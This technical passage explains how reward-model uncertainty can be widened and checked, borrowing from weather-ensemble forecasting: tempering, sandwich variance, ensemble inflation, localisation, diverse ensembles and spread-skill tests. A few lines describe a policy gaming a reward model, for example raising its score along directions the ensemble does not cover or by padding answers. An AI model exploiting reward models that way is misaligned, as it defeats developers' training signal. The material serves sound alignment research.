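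| Method | Standard deviation, 10,000 labels | Standard deviation, 1,000,000 labels | Distance from 0.307 to 0.4 at 1,000,000 labels, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No widening | 0.020 | 0.002 | 46 |
| Tempering with a power of 0.19 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 20 |
| Inflation by 1.01 at every label | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Parameter noise, U = 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Parameter noise, U = 0.0000011 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 2 |

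Multiplying the posterior variance by a fixed factor at every label makes it keep growing in directions that no comparison covers, a fault meteorologists also found where observations are sparse. A factor of 1.01 increases the variance in such a direction about 21,000-fold over 1,000 labels, and any penalty on uncertainty would then rule out every answer that differs in that direction. Adding parameter noise with a variance of 0.0001 at each label increases the variance by only 0.1 over the same 1,000 labels. These figures are calculations for a single parameter. No study seems to have tested repeated multiplicative inflation on a reward posterior.

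The drawback of a floor is that the posterior never becomes certain, even when the model is right. In a filter, the floor also keeps the gain above zero, so the estimate never settles. With U at 0.0001, the fitted gap keeps scattering around 0.307 with a standard deviation of 0.10, even after a million labels from people whose preferences never change. A nonzero gain is useful if preferences drift. If they are stable, developers would do better to fit the reward to all the labels and add a constant only to the reported variance.

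The comparisons don't show how high the floor should be, since people who all had a gap of 0.307 would make the same picks, and no floor would be needed. If the minority's gap is −4, the fitted value is 0.14 and the average is −0.4, so the floor has to be 0.27, six times as high as before. To choose between these values, developers would need other evidence, such as how strongly people say they prefer one option.

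Even a correctly set floor may change the policy very little. With a variance penalty and β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.046 lowers the tactful answer's advantage by 0.011, so the policy favours that answer by 19 to 1 instead of 22 to 1. The wider posterior accurately reflects the uncertainty about a gap of 0.4, but it gives the policy no information that many users want the other answer.

### Correcting the width for repeated annotators

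When 1,000 people gave ten labels each, the posterior's standard deviation was 0.020, but the estimate's actual standard deviation was 0.050. Only the posterior's width is wrong, and a sandwich variance corrects it by using J, the observed variability of the labels' pulls on the estimate. With one parameter, raising the likelihood to the power H/J gives exactly the same correction, where H is the log-likelihood's curvature per label. Here that power is 0.244/1.50 = 0.16.

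Hoff and Wakefield (2018), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, use the sandwich covariance to build a posterior that can include a prior. They replace the likelihood of the individual data points with the approximate distribution of the best-fitting estimate, a normal distribution centered on the pseudo-true value with the sandwich covariance. Because J is also unknown, they give it a prior too and draw the parameter and J alternately, each given the latest value of the other.

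They tested this on a regression in which the noise grew with the input, although the model assumed constant noise. With 500 data points, 95% intervals from the ordinary posterior contained the true slope 68% of the time, and those from the sandwich versions did so 93% to 94% of the time. With only ten data points, coverage was 65% to 69% when a single estimate of J was plugged in. Averaging over J raised this to 87%, or to 95% with a weak and accurate prior on the slope. The ten-point result matters for reward models because J has to be estimated across annotators, so ten people who give a thousand labels each count as a sample of ten.

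A method that Luo and Ji evaluate, the infinitesimal jackknife, gets a similar correction from draws that developers may already have. For each draw from the posterior, they record the quantity of interest, g, and the log-probability L_k of everything that annotator k answered. Annotator k's influence and the corrected variance of g are then

I_k = K · Cov(L_k, g),

Σ (I_k − Ī)² / (K(K − 1)),

where K is the number of annotators, the covariance is across draws, and Ī is the mean influence.

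In the example, g is the gap between the tactful and the blunt answer. Someone who picked the tactful answer all ten times raises the fitted g by about 0.0017, and someone who always picked the blunt one lowers it by about 0.0024. Combining these influences across 1,000 people gives the correct standard deviation of 0.050. The alternative is to resample the annotators and refit the model many times, which Luo and Ji estimate takes roughly 60 times as much computation in typical settings. The Bayesian linear head and PreferenceEKF can both supply the draws for this correction, but no study seems to have applied it to a reward model. Doing so would require a record of who gave each label.

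Both corrections keep the posterior centred on the pseudo-true value. In Hoff and Wakefield's regression, that value was the slope they wanted to estimate, so correcting the width was enough. For the two groups of annotators, the pseudo-true value is 0.307 rather than the average gap.

### Choosing the power from the data

When the right power is unknown, SafeBayes estimates it from how well the posterior predicts. Grünwald and van Ommen propose this method as a remedy for their regression failure. It tries a list of powers, for example 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. For each power, it goes through the data in order. At each point, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points, then the expected loss if a single candidate drawn at random from that posterior predicts the current point. It selects the power with the lowest total loss.

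The random draw is essential because scoring averaged predictions would hide disagreement among the posterior's candidates. Suppose half the candidates give an outcome a probability of 90% and half give it 10%. If the outcome occurs, the averaged prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69, while a random candidate has an expected loss of 1.20. Grünwald and van Ommen found that scoring averaged predictions leads to powers too close to 1 to help. When they fitted 100 points, about half of them noiseless, with polynomials of up to degree 50, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted very well, while the ordinary posterior overfitted.

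SafeBayes lowers the power only when the posterior's candidates still disagree. In the example with two groups, the posterior is already tightly concentrated around 0.307. A lower power would only spread the draws more widely around the best predictor, so SafeBayes would return a power of 1, even when repeated annotators make the reported width far too small. SafeBayes may be more useful for a reward model with thousands of dimensions and few comparisons, where the posterior has not yet settled.

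In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin (2020) tested SafeBayes against three alternatives. Holmes and Walker's method picks the power at which the data move the posterior about as much as expected if the model were right. Lyddon and colleagues' method estimates H and J and sets the power so that the posterior's overall spread matches a bootstrap's. Syring and Martin's method resamples the dataset many times, computes a 95% interval from each resample, and adjusts the power until 95% of these intervals contain the estimate from the original data.

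The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value in the most severely misspecified settings. In the linear regression the noise depended on the inputs, and in the logistic regression the curve that turns a score into a probability had the wrong shape.

| Method | Linear, 100 points | Linear, 400 points | Logistic, 100 points | Logistic, 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
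| Holmes and Walker | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |
| Syring and Martin | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |

In the linear regression, the posterior was centred correctly but too narrow. Syring and Martin's method, which tunes the power directly for interval coverage, did best, with an average power of about 0.5. Lyddon and colleagues' method gave powers above 1, which narrowed the posterior further. With milder misspecification, all four methods did reasonably well.

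The logistic results are more relevant to reward models because the Bradley-Terry formula is a logistic regression. Wu and Martin wanted to estimate the point at which patients become more likely than not to report that a treatment helped, and using the wrong curve biased the estimate. Increasing the sample from 100 to 400 patients halved the length of the intervals but reduced the typical error only from 0.59 to 0.50, so coverage fell sharply with every method.

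They fixed this case by changing the loss. They scored each possible cutoff by how many patients it misclassified, instead of fitting a curve, and used that count in place of the log-loss in the tempered posterior. With 400 patients, Syring and Martin's method then reached 96% coverage, with intervals almost three times as long as before, while SafeBayes reached 62%. The new loss worked because it is lowest at the cutoff they wanted to estimate. No loss can do the same for the average reward gap if each person makes only one comparison, because those choices don't determine the gap.

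A single power also widens the posterior by the same factor in every direction, while the sandwich corrects each direction separately. Suppose J is 6.1 times H for tact, as with ten labels per person, and equal to H for another quality that everyone judges alike. Suppose also that H is the same for both qualities. Lyddon and colleagues' formula then averages the two ideal powers, 0.16 and 1, to get 0.58. This widens both variances by a factor of 1.7, which is too little for tact and too much for the other quality.

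Syring and Martin's method should work when the same annotators supply many labels, if developers resample annotators along with all their labels. If they resample individual labels, the resampled datasets will vary as little as the posterior assumes, and the method will make no correction. Wu and Martin used no preference data, though, and nobody seems to have compared these methods on a reward posterior.

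### Recent reward models that weaken the evidence

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, use a tempered posterior over the members of a reward ensemble. Their reward model scores partial solutions to reasoning problems by the probability that the finished answer will be correct. To obtain labels, a language model completes each partial solution several times and a judge counts the successes. Each member then gets a weight proportional to

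likelihood^(1/β₁) · e^(−r/β₂),

where r is the member's score. The first factor favours members that predict the success counts well, and a β₁ above 1 tempers it. For example, if 12 of 16 completions succeed, a member that predicted 75% gets about eight times the weight of one that predicted 50%. With β₁ = 4 it gets only 1.7 times the weight. The second factor favours low scores, as the imaginary opponent in the derivation of pessimistic rewards does. New problems have no success counts, so a small network, trained on held-out data, predicts the first factor for them.

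The second factor addresses a posterior centred on the wrong value. The model that completes the training solutions is often stronger than the model whose solutions the reward model will later score, so the predicted chances of success are too high. On four benchmarks, the method reduced average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186 compared with a standard reward model. When it chose the best of 16 answers, average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. Removing the first factor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 points, depending on the benchmark, and removing the second lowered it by 0.6 to 1.1. These tests measure each factor as a whole, so they don't isolate the benefit of tempering. The final score is a weighted average of the members' scores, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them, and the method still overrates any answer that every member overrates.

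Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, build a limit on certainty into the training loss. Their reward model takes up to 16 example comparisons along with the pair being judged, and returns a distribution over the probability that people prefer the first answer. One term of the loss measures how well the model predicts the label, and the other penalizes departure from a uniform distribution, with a weight w equal to a constant divided by the number of examples. They prove that for any labelled pair the loss is lowest at a finite level of confidence, equivalent to 2 + 1/w observations.

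The same calculation extends to a pair on which people disagree. With 16 examples and a constant of 1, w is 1/16, and the best distribution for the tactful and the blunt answer has a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Those figures are the same whether the pair has a hundred training labels or a million, so the loss sets a minimum variance. That minimum depends on the number of examples and a constant chosen in advance, not on how wrong the model is. The result also assumes that the network's output for each pair can be set independently, whereas a real network has to generalise from one pair to the next. More examples raised accuracy on a reward-model benchmark from 60.5% to 70.8%, which shows that the model learns from them but doesn't test whether its uncertainty estimates match its errors.

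## Errors in directions the ensemble does not contain

Inflation can enlarge only the differences that already exist between an ensemble's members. Suppose one member forecasts 10 degrees in one town and 5 in another, while a second member forecasts 12 and 7. Both forecasts make the first town 5 degrees warmer. Multiplying the members' distances from the mean by ten changes the first member's forecasts to 1 and −4 and the second's to 21 and 16, so the towns are still 5 degrees apart in each. If thermometers then read 14 and 6, the filter shifts the forecasts for both towns by the same amount and leaves the gap at 5, although the measured gap is 8.

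The members' deviations from their mean sum to zero, so N members can differ in at most N − 1 independent directions. In every other direction, the ensemble's variance is zero, and so is the gain. Chen, in the University of Reading course slides *The Ensemble Kalman filter, Part II*, notes that corrections stay within the ensemble's directions even if the observations indicate a correction outside them.

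Yang and DelSole tested ensembles of various sizes on the 40-variable Lorenz-96 model in *A Diffusive Kalman Filter and a Parameterization for Null Space Covariances*. With ten members, the filter diverged whatever inflation they used, and inflation alone prevented divergence only with about 15 members or more. Real forecasts fall much further short of the ensemble size they would need, typically using fewer than 100 members for more than 100,000 variables.

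Grudzien, Carrassi and Bocquet (2018), in *Chaotic dynamics and the role of covariance inflation*, showed that a chaotic system carries errors from directions outside the ensemble into those it covers. The filter then underestimates its error even in the directions the ensemble covers, and would do so with perfect estimates of every noise level and no sampling error. Inflation partly compensates for this.

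### What an embedding leaves out

A Bayesian linear head has the same blind spot. Its variance for the difference in reward between two answers is

(z − z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z − z′),

where z and z′ are their embeddings. If the embeddings are identical, this is zero, whatever people think of the two answers. Tempering the posterior or multiplying its covariance leaves it at zero. *RewardUQ* calculates its bounds from each answer's own interval, so its range for such a pair has some width, but the range is centred on 50% and shrinks as people compare other answers.

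Embeddings may rarely match exactly, but training can bring them close together. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) showed that training a network together with an uncertainty layer on top, without constraints, moves the features of inputs far from the data towards those of the training points. An answer unlike any that people compared can then get a small uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues, who calculate their confidence region from the reward model's last layer alone, suggest that earlier layers might give better estimates.

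An ensemble of linear heads on one frozen language model covers even less. Five heads differ in at most four directions, about 0.1% of the dimensions of an embedding with 4,096 entries. If those four directions are unrelated to the mean reward, a change in the embedding that avoids them can raise the mean score more than 99% as fast as the steepest change, without increasing the spread. This is a worst case because a policy can't choose embeddings freely, but penalizing the spread does nothing to prevent it.

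### How forecasters supply missing directions

Forecasters can add random noise in directions the ensemble lacks. Scheffler and colleagues tried multiplying the ensemble's main directions and adding noise only in the others. This reduced the error by 2% compared with multiplication alone, from 0.0163 to 0.0160. They also tried a version without random draws, in which they calculated how much to enlarge the ensemble's weaker directions. This reduced the error by 7%, to 0.0152. With half the variables observed, the reductions were 2% and 9%. TheSecond version adds no new directions, so in these tests, strengthening directions the 32 members already had reduced the error more than adding others at random.

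Forecasters can also mix the ensemble's covariance with a fixed one from past weather, which covers every direction:

(1 − β) · P_ensemble + β · P_past.

In the example with two towns, the ensemble gives each town a variance of 2 and the pair a covariance of 2. If past weather gives a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, the mixture with β = 0.5 has a variance of 3 and a covariance of 1.5. The variance of the temperature gap between the towns therefore rises from 0 to 3. If each thermometer has an error variance of 1, the filter now moves its estimate of the gap from 5 to 6.8.

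Yang and DelSole used the average covariance of all earlier forecasts, but only in the directions their ten-member ensemble did not contain. This stopped the filter from diverging only when they also used inflation, and the error was then close to that of the best conventional filter they could tune. They also tried treating the uncertainty in the missing directions as infinite, but this made the filter follow the noise in the observations too closely.

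Other methods vary the forecast model itself. Stochastic physics adds random changes to processes such as heating or small-scale winds while the model runs, and a multi-model ensemble uses different forecast models for different members. But more realistic variety doesn't guarantee a better forecast, as Whitaker and Hamill found with random energy in their model's winds.

In localisation, the forecaster multiplies each covariance by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the distance between the two places grows. A small ensemble produces many long-range correlations by chance, and the factor shrinks or removes them. A factor of 0.5 for the two towns would cut their covariance from 2 to 1 and raise the variance of the gap from 0 to 2. Each region then becomes a nearly separate problem, for which a few dozen members may be enough.

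The method needs a measure of distance, which Chen points out is already unclear for some satellite observations because they have no definite location. A reward model's parameters have no locations at all. *Sampling error correction in ensemble Kalman inversion* (2021) describes a possible substitute that corrects each estimated correlation for sampling error and can move an ensemble in directions it did not originally contain. No one seems to have tried it on a reward model.

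### Directions that the weather keeps alive

Multiplying the ensemble's spread by an inflation factor adds no directions in a single step, but Scheffler and colleagues found that doing it repeatedly can keep more directions in the ensemble. In their version of Lorenz-96, small errors persist or grow in 14 directions and eventually die out in the other 26. With a perfect forecast model and a factor of about 1.01, the ensemble settled into those 14 directions. With model errors and a factor of about 1.21, it covered up to 27. To separate the effects of model error and inflation, the researchers also ran the perfect model with a factor of 1.18 and the flawed one with 1.025, and found that the number of directions depended mainly on the inflation factor.

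A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the forecast multiplies a small difference between members by m in every cycle, and inflation multiplies it by √λ. Observations hardly reduce a tiny difference, so it survives if m·√λ is greater than 1. With λ = 1.21, differences survive in every direction where the forecast shrinks them by less than 9% per cycle. With λ = 1.01, the limit is 0.5%. Scheffler and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear model also pushes members slightly out of their shared directions in each forecast, and that inflation then amplifies these departures. The extra directions do not always help, since larger values of λ raised the error when the forecast model was perfect.

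Reward parameters have no forecast step that could create differences between members in new directions, and multiplying zero by λ still gives zero. The same problem occurs in ensemble Kalman inversion, which uses the same kind of filter to estimate fixed parameters. In an experiment in *Ensemble Kalman Inversion as an Inertial Interacting Particle System* (2026), the members initially differed in six directions. The standard method could not move them in any other direction, with or without multiplicative inflation, so it could not fit the data to the required accuracy. Giving the members initial velocities in six other directions allowed them to move beyond the original six. *Localization in Ensemble Kalman inversion* (2022) uses localisation to reach new directions, and *Dropout Ensemble Kalman inversion for high dimensional inverse problems* (2023) uses dropout.

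The benefit that Scheffler and colleagues found therefore doesn't transfer to a filter over fixed reward parameters. PreferenceEKF, for example, can adjust its network only along the 200 directions chosen at the start, and its parameter noise increases uncertainty only along those directions. The benefit might transfer if developers push an ensemble's members apart and then train them further, since training a neural network is nonlinear. But training changes the members mainly in response to the comparisons, so it would probably create little variety on qualities that nobody compared. This too seems to be untested.

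### Building variety into a reward ensemble

Developers can instead choose members that differ from the start. Separate pretraining runs are the best-supported option. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, such runs removed about a third of a single model's losses, but each member requires a full pretraining run. Using existing models from different families is the closest counterpart to a multi-model forecast and requires much less compute. It exposes some errors, such as a bias toward long answers, but not those that the families share.

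Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, looked for variety within a single base model. Each of their five members was an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. Ordinary adapters turned out too similar, so the researchers stacked the adapters' input matrices into one matrix A and rewarded a high value of

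(sum of A's singular values) / (square root of the sum of their squares).

For two adapters with one unit-length row each, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular. The adapters made up only 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, although calculating the singular values took extra time.

On human comparisons of assistant answers, accuracy was 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 72.0% for the varied ones. On Reddit summaries, the extra variety did not affect accuracy, but it changed how the spread behaved during training. With ordinary adapters, the spread rose quickly at first and then hardly distinguished good outputs from overoptimised ones. With varied adapters, it kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. Subtracting the varied adapters' spread from the reward eliminated overoptimisation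 on the summaries, as judged by a larger reward model.

The size of the spread is harder to interpret. Zhai and colleagues fitted the average of the five scores to the comparisons, not each score separately, so the data provide little information about how far apart the members should be, and the weight on the variety term may largely determine the spread. Their calibration errors don't help to interpret it either, because they are close to 0.5 for every method, while a model that gave every pair a 50% chance would have scored about 0.2.

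*RewardUQ* keeps the ensemble members different with a penalty that pulls each one towards its own random starting weights. In the earlier example, 99 comparisons were between answers that differ in length but not in politeness. If the starting weights have a spread of 1, the pull is as strong as that example's prior, and the comparisons are treated as a linear regression, the members end up with a spread of 1 on politeness and 0.01 on length. The Bayesian posterior had uncertainties of 1 and 0.1. The members' spread is therefore correct for politeness, where there are no data, but a tenth of the correct width for length, where there are many, because the penalty leaves out the sampling error of the comparisons. Fitting each member to its own resample of the comparisons would restore the missing part.

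*RewardUQ* found no method that was best in every test. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but small networks with the pull beat it on one dataset. Both depend on a frozen embedding, and both did worse than adapters or dropout when that embedding came from a general language model. They did much better with a base model already trained on about 26 million comparisons. This fits the geometry, since heads can't recover what the embedding omits. Every head built on that model also inherits any errors in those comparisons.

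### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Distance-aware methods need only one model, and measure how far an input is from the training data. For this to work, as *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) explains, the features have to preserve distances, at least roughly:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂),

where f turns an input into features and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound stops different inputs from collapsing onto the same features. van Amersfoort and colleagues imposed such a constraint and got better uncertainty estimates than earlier single-model methods. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that none of the earlier methods based on distance or density could compete with ensembles of separately trained networks.

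In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to preferences. Their model reads both answers together and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the arbitrary constant that can be added to separate scores. It limits how much parts of the network can stretch distances, and its last layer approximates a Gaussian process in which the similarity of two inputs falls as e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their features.

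This addresses the fault of the five straight-line reward models, which kept raising the score of padded answers. Their comparisons included no answer with a thoroughness above 1. If one unit of thoroughness is one unit of distance, an answer at 5 has a similarity of only 0.0003 to the nearest compared answer. At that distance, an exact Gaussian process would return to its full prior uncertainty, and its predicted advantage would fall towards zero.

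Xu and colleagues trained the model on 6,766 comparisons. Its accuracy was within a percentage point of an ordinary model's, and its uncertainty was higher on two unfamiliar benchmarks than on data like its training set. They then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower language model, to judge. The table shows the resulting accuracy on one benchmark.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
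|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Judging the most uncertain 9% of pairs took 245 seconds in total, compared with 361 seconds for a random 24% and 1,113 seconds for all pairs. The gains in policy training were smaller. Sending about 18% of pairs to the judge raised the win rate on one test from 28.1% to 29.8% when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty, and to 28.5% when they were chosen at random.

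These results show that the uncertainty ranks pairs usefully, but they don't show that it is large enough. The model divides its predicted difference by the uncertainty, which exceeded 1.45 for only 2% of the pairs in the table. Dividing by 1.45 lowers a prediction of 95% only to 88%. Distance is also a crude guide to a text's value. Adding "not" to an answer changes it very little by most measures of distance, but can turn good advice into bad.

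### When everyone learns from the same annotators

None of these methods varies the annotators. If annotators never check facts, ensemble members with different pretraining, model families or adapters can all learn to reward confident false claims. A distance-aware model is no safer, because its uncertainty is lowest where comparisons are densest, even if the labels there are wrong.

Developers could train each ensemble member on labels from a separate group of annotators. In the earlier population, where 1,000 people label ten pairs each, five members trained on resampled labels have a spread of about 0.02, but five members that each learn from a separate 200 people have a spread of about 0.11. Dividing the larger spread by √5 gives 0.050, the real standard deviation of those five members' average. However, each member sees only a fifth of the data.

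All five members would still centre on the pseudo-true gap of 0.307, because all the annotators come from one population and answer the same kind of question. To change that, some members would need a different source of evidence, such as annotators who have a fact-checking tool and time to use it. Those members would score the confident false claim differently from the rest, so the ensemble's spread would include errors in that direction. No study seems to have tested a reward ensemble built this way.

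## How forecasters test an ensemble's spread against its error

Ensemble members that learn from different evidence disagree more, but their spread may still be too small. Weather forecasters test for this by comparing an ensemble's error with its spread over many past forecasts.

### The spread-skill relation

In a sound ensemble, the truth and the members are exchangeable, which means that swapping the truth with any member would leave their joint statistics unchanged. For a single forecast, the truth and the N members are then like N + 1 draws from one distribution with variance v. The truth's average squared distance from the centre is v, and that of the members' mean is v/N. The two errors are independent, so

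average squared error of the ensemble mean = v + v/N = (N + 1)/N · (average ensemble variance).

Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, start from this spread-skill relation to critique how forecasting centres apply it. For five members the factor is 1.2, so a sound ensemble's typical error is √1.2, or 1.10, times its spread. For 50 members the typical error is 1.01 times the spread.

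Forecasters usually report the ratio of spread to error. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) corrects this ratio for ensemble size, so a sound ensemble of any size has a ratio of 1, and a lower value means too little spread. The earlier reward ensemble, with a spread of 0.3 and a typical error of 1.5, would have a ratio of 0.22 if it had five members. To average spread over several days, forecasters have to average the variances and then take the square root. Spreads of 1 and 3 on two days have an average variance of 5, which gives a spread of 2.2, while averaging the standard deviations would give 2.

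The comparison needs two corrections to be fair. Observations also contain errors, so forecasters subtract the observation error variance R from the squared gaps. Without this step, a sound 50-member ensemble with a spread of 1 would seem to have a ratio of 0.71 if the thermometers also had a typical error of 1. Forecasters also subtract the square of any constant bias, which inflation can't remove. They must do this separately at each location, because a bias of +1 degree in one town and −1 in another would cancel in a joint average.

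### Why the average is not enough

Suppose half of all days are calm, with a typical forecast error of 0.5 degrees, and half are stormy, with a typical error of 2 degrees. A large ensemble with a spread of 2 degrees on calm days and 0.5 on stormy days has the right average variance, so it passes the test. But it is overconfident on stormy days, when the typical error is four times the spread.

Forecasters therefore also sort their forecasts into bins by predicted spread and compare spread with error in each bin. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for several global ensembles, with equally many forecasts in each bin. (ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.) Spread predicted error only moderately well one day ahead, but six days ahead it generally captured how the error varied with place and time. Short forecasts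 are harder to judge because forecasters often use their own corrected estimate of the atmosphere as the truth, and errors in that estimate matter more when the forecast error is small.

An ensemble can pass even the binned test when its spread gives no warning of storms. In the example, an ensemble with a spread of 1.46 every day passes because its average variance is right and all its forecasts fall into one bin. Grouping the forecasts by season or type of weather would reveal the fault.

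Grouping forecasts into bins by spread is a better test than correlating spread with individual errors. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, note that the correlation need not be high even for a perfect ensemble, and that it should be larger where spread varies more from day to day. If an ensemble's spread is correctly 0.5 on calm days and 2 on stormy ones, and its errors follow bell curves, the correlation between spread and the size of the error is only 0.56. About one stormy day in five still has an error below 0.5. Whitaker and Loughe expect spread to be most useful when it is unusually large or small.

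### The rank histogram

Another test, the rank histogram, uses only the order of the values. The forecaster sorts the N members from lowest to highest, which divides the scale into N + 1 intervals, and notes which interval contains the truth. If the truth and the members are exchangeable, each interval is equally likely to contain the truth, so the counts over many forecasts form a flat histogram.

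The truth therefore falls outside the whole range of a sound ensemble with probability 2/(N + 1), which is one time in three for five members and about 4% for 50. If the ensemble is too narrow, the truth falls outside more often than this and the histogram is U-shaped. The ensemble of five whose errors had a correlation of 0.9 was overconfident by a factor of three. If the errors follow bell curves, the truth would fall outside its range 71% of the time. A hump in the middle of the histogram indicates too much spread, and a slope indicates bias.

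A U shape can also have other causes. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns about biases that depend on the situation. If forecasts are too warm in winter and too cold in summer, the truth often falls below the ensemble in one season and above it in the other, which fills both ends of the histogram. Observation error can also produce a U shape. If a well-calibrated five-member ensemble has a spread of 1 and the thermometers have a typical error of 1, the readings fall outside the ensemble's range 46% of the time instead of 33%. Forecasters can correct for this by adding a random error of the same size to each member before ranking. They also need independent cases, since readings from neighbouring towns on the same day mostly repeat the same forecast error.

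### When more spread is the wrong remedy

Dirkson and Buehner show that an ensemble can appear to have too little spread on both tests even when its spread should be reduced. In one of their simulations, every member varied twice as much around the long-term average as the real weather did. Each member had a correlation of 0.9 with the truth and with every other member. If the weather's own standard deviation is 1, these settings imply a spread of 0.63 and a typical error of 1.00, and the histogram was U-shaped.

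The ensemble's mean was too extreme, so the correct remedy was to halve each member's departure from the long-term average, which reduced both the spread and the error to about 0.32. Adding noise until the spread reached 1.00 also satisfied both tests, but it didn't correct the mean, so the error stayed three times as large as necessary.

Dirkson and Buehner found a milder case in real forecasts from Canada's 20-member global ensemble. After correction for bias, its five-day temperature forecasts for the southeastern United States in summer had almost exactly the right spread by the usual test. But the members varied too much from one forecast to the next, and the ensemble predicted unusually hot days too often. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking directly whether the members and the truth have the same long-term mean and variance, and whether the members correlate with the truth as strongly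 as with each other.

### One score for accuracy and spread

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, combines accuracy and spread in a single number. For members x_i and an observation y it is

CRPS = (1/N) · Σ |x_i − y| − (1/(2N²)) · Σ Σ |x_i − x_k|,

where the double sum covers all pairs of members. The first term is the members' average distance from the observation. The second gives credit for their distance from each other, and a lower score is better. For a single forecast, the score is simply the absolute error.

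If the members forecast 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 degrees and the thermometer reads 13, the score is 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2. Doubling the members' distances from their mean improves it to 3.4 − 1.6 = 1.8. If the thermometer reads 10, the same doubling worsens the score from 0.4 to 0.8. Extra spread therefore improves the average score only if large misses are frequent enough, and a forecaster who knows the true distribution cannot improve the average score by reporting anything else.

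The formula slightly favours narrow ensembles when N is small. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe a fair version, which replaces N² in the second term with N(N − 1). This raises the credit for spread in the example from 0.8 to 1.0.

The CRPS is a weak test of overconfidence. If errors follow a bell curve and the ensemble is large, a spread of either one third or twice the correct size raises the average score by only about 16%. An ensemble with small errors and a badly wrong spread can therefore score better than one with larger errors and the right spread, so forecasters still need the other tests.

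### Checking the assumed errors against the gaps

Data assimilation offers a further check. Let d be the gap between an observation and the forecast, and e the gap that remains after the correction. In 2005 Gérald Desroziers and colleagues proposed comparing the averages of products of these gaps with the variances the filter assumes. For a single number with forecast variance P and observation variance R, both correct,

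average of d² = P + R,

average of e·d = R,

average of (d − e)·d = P.

Adaptive inflation relies on the relation for d². The other two give separate estimates of the forecast and instrument error variances, but those estimates can be wrong. The filter described earlier assumed a forecast variance of 0.25 when the real one was 4, with a thermometer variance of 1. The squared gaps average 5 instead of the expected 1.25, so the check detects a problem. But the filter's gain is 0.2, so the other two relations assign 20% of the 5 to the forecast and 80% to the thermometer. They give P = 1 and R = 4, when the true values are P = 4 and R = 1.

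Repeating the calculation with these new values gives the same result, because their ratio still gives a gain of 0.2. Forecasters need either independent knowledge of the thermometer's error or several observations whose errors have a different pattern from the forecast's. For example, if two towns have separate thermometers with unrelated errors, multiplying the two towns' gaps together and averaging the products leaves only the error that the forecasts for both towns share.

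### Correcting the forecast afterwards

Statistical post-processing uses past errors to correct the mean and the variance of a finished forecast. Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues introduced one of the standard methods in 2005, ensemble model output statistics. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, use a version in which the new mean μ and variance σ² are

μ = a + b² · (ensemble mean),

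σ² = c² + d² · (ensemble variance).

The forecaster chooses a, b, c and d to minimise the CRPS over recent pairs of forecasts and observations. Here d is a fitted constant, not a gap. The squares keep the multipliers and the added variance from being negative.

Suppose the ensemble forecast for a town was 1 degree too cold on average over the past 60 days, and b is 1. The ensemble's variance was 1 on 30 quiet days and 4 on 30 unsettled days. After the forecaster adds the missing degree, the average squared errors are 3.0 on quiet days and 4.5 on unsettled ones. So c and d must satisfy c² + d² = 3.0 and c² + 4d² = 4.5, which gives d² = 0.5 and c² = 2.5. If tomorrow's ensemble has a mean of 14 degrees and a variance of 4, the corrected forecast is 15 degrees with a standard deviation of √4.5, or about 2.1 degrees.

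A single inflation factor can't make this correction. The average variance has to grow from 2.5 to 3.75, a factor of 1.5. But multiplying every variance by 1.5 gives 1.5 on quiet days, which is half the correct value, and 6 on unsettled days, which is too high. *Singular vector ensemble forecasting systems and the prediction of flow dependent uncertainty* describes a real case in which the uncertainty needed to be higher on average but vary less from day to day.

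Bayesian model averaging, another method that Adrian Raftery and colleagues published in 2005, puts a bell curve around each member's bias-corrected forecast and averages the curves, giving more weight to members that did better recently. The width of the curves accounts for uncertainty that the spread among members leaves out.

Kocsis and Baran tested post-processing on wind speed at 9,246 weather stations. They fitted the four constants separately for each station and each number of days ahead, using the previous 60 days, and evaluated the forecasts from September 13 to November 30, 2025. Their predictive distribution was a bell curve cut off at zero, because wind speed can't be negative.

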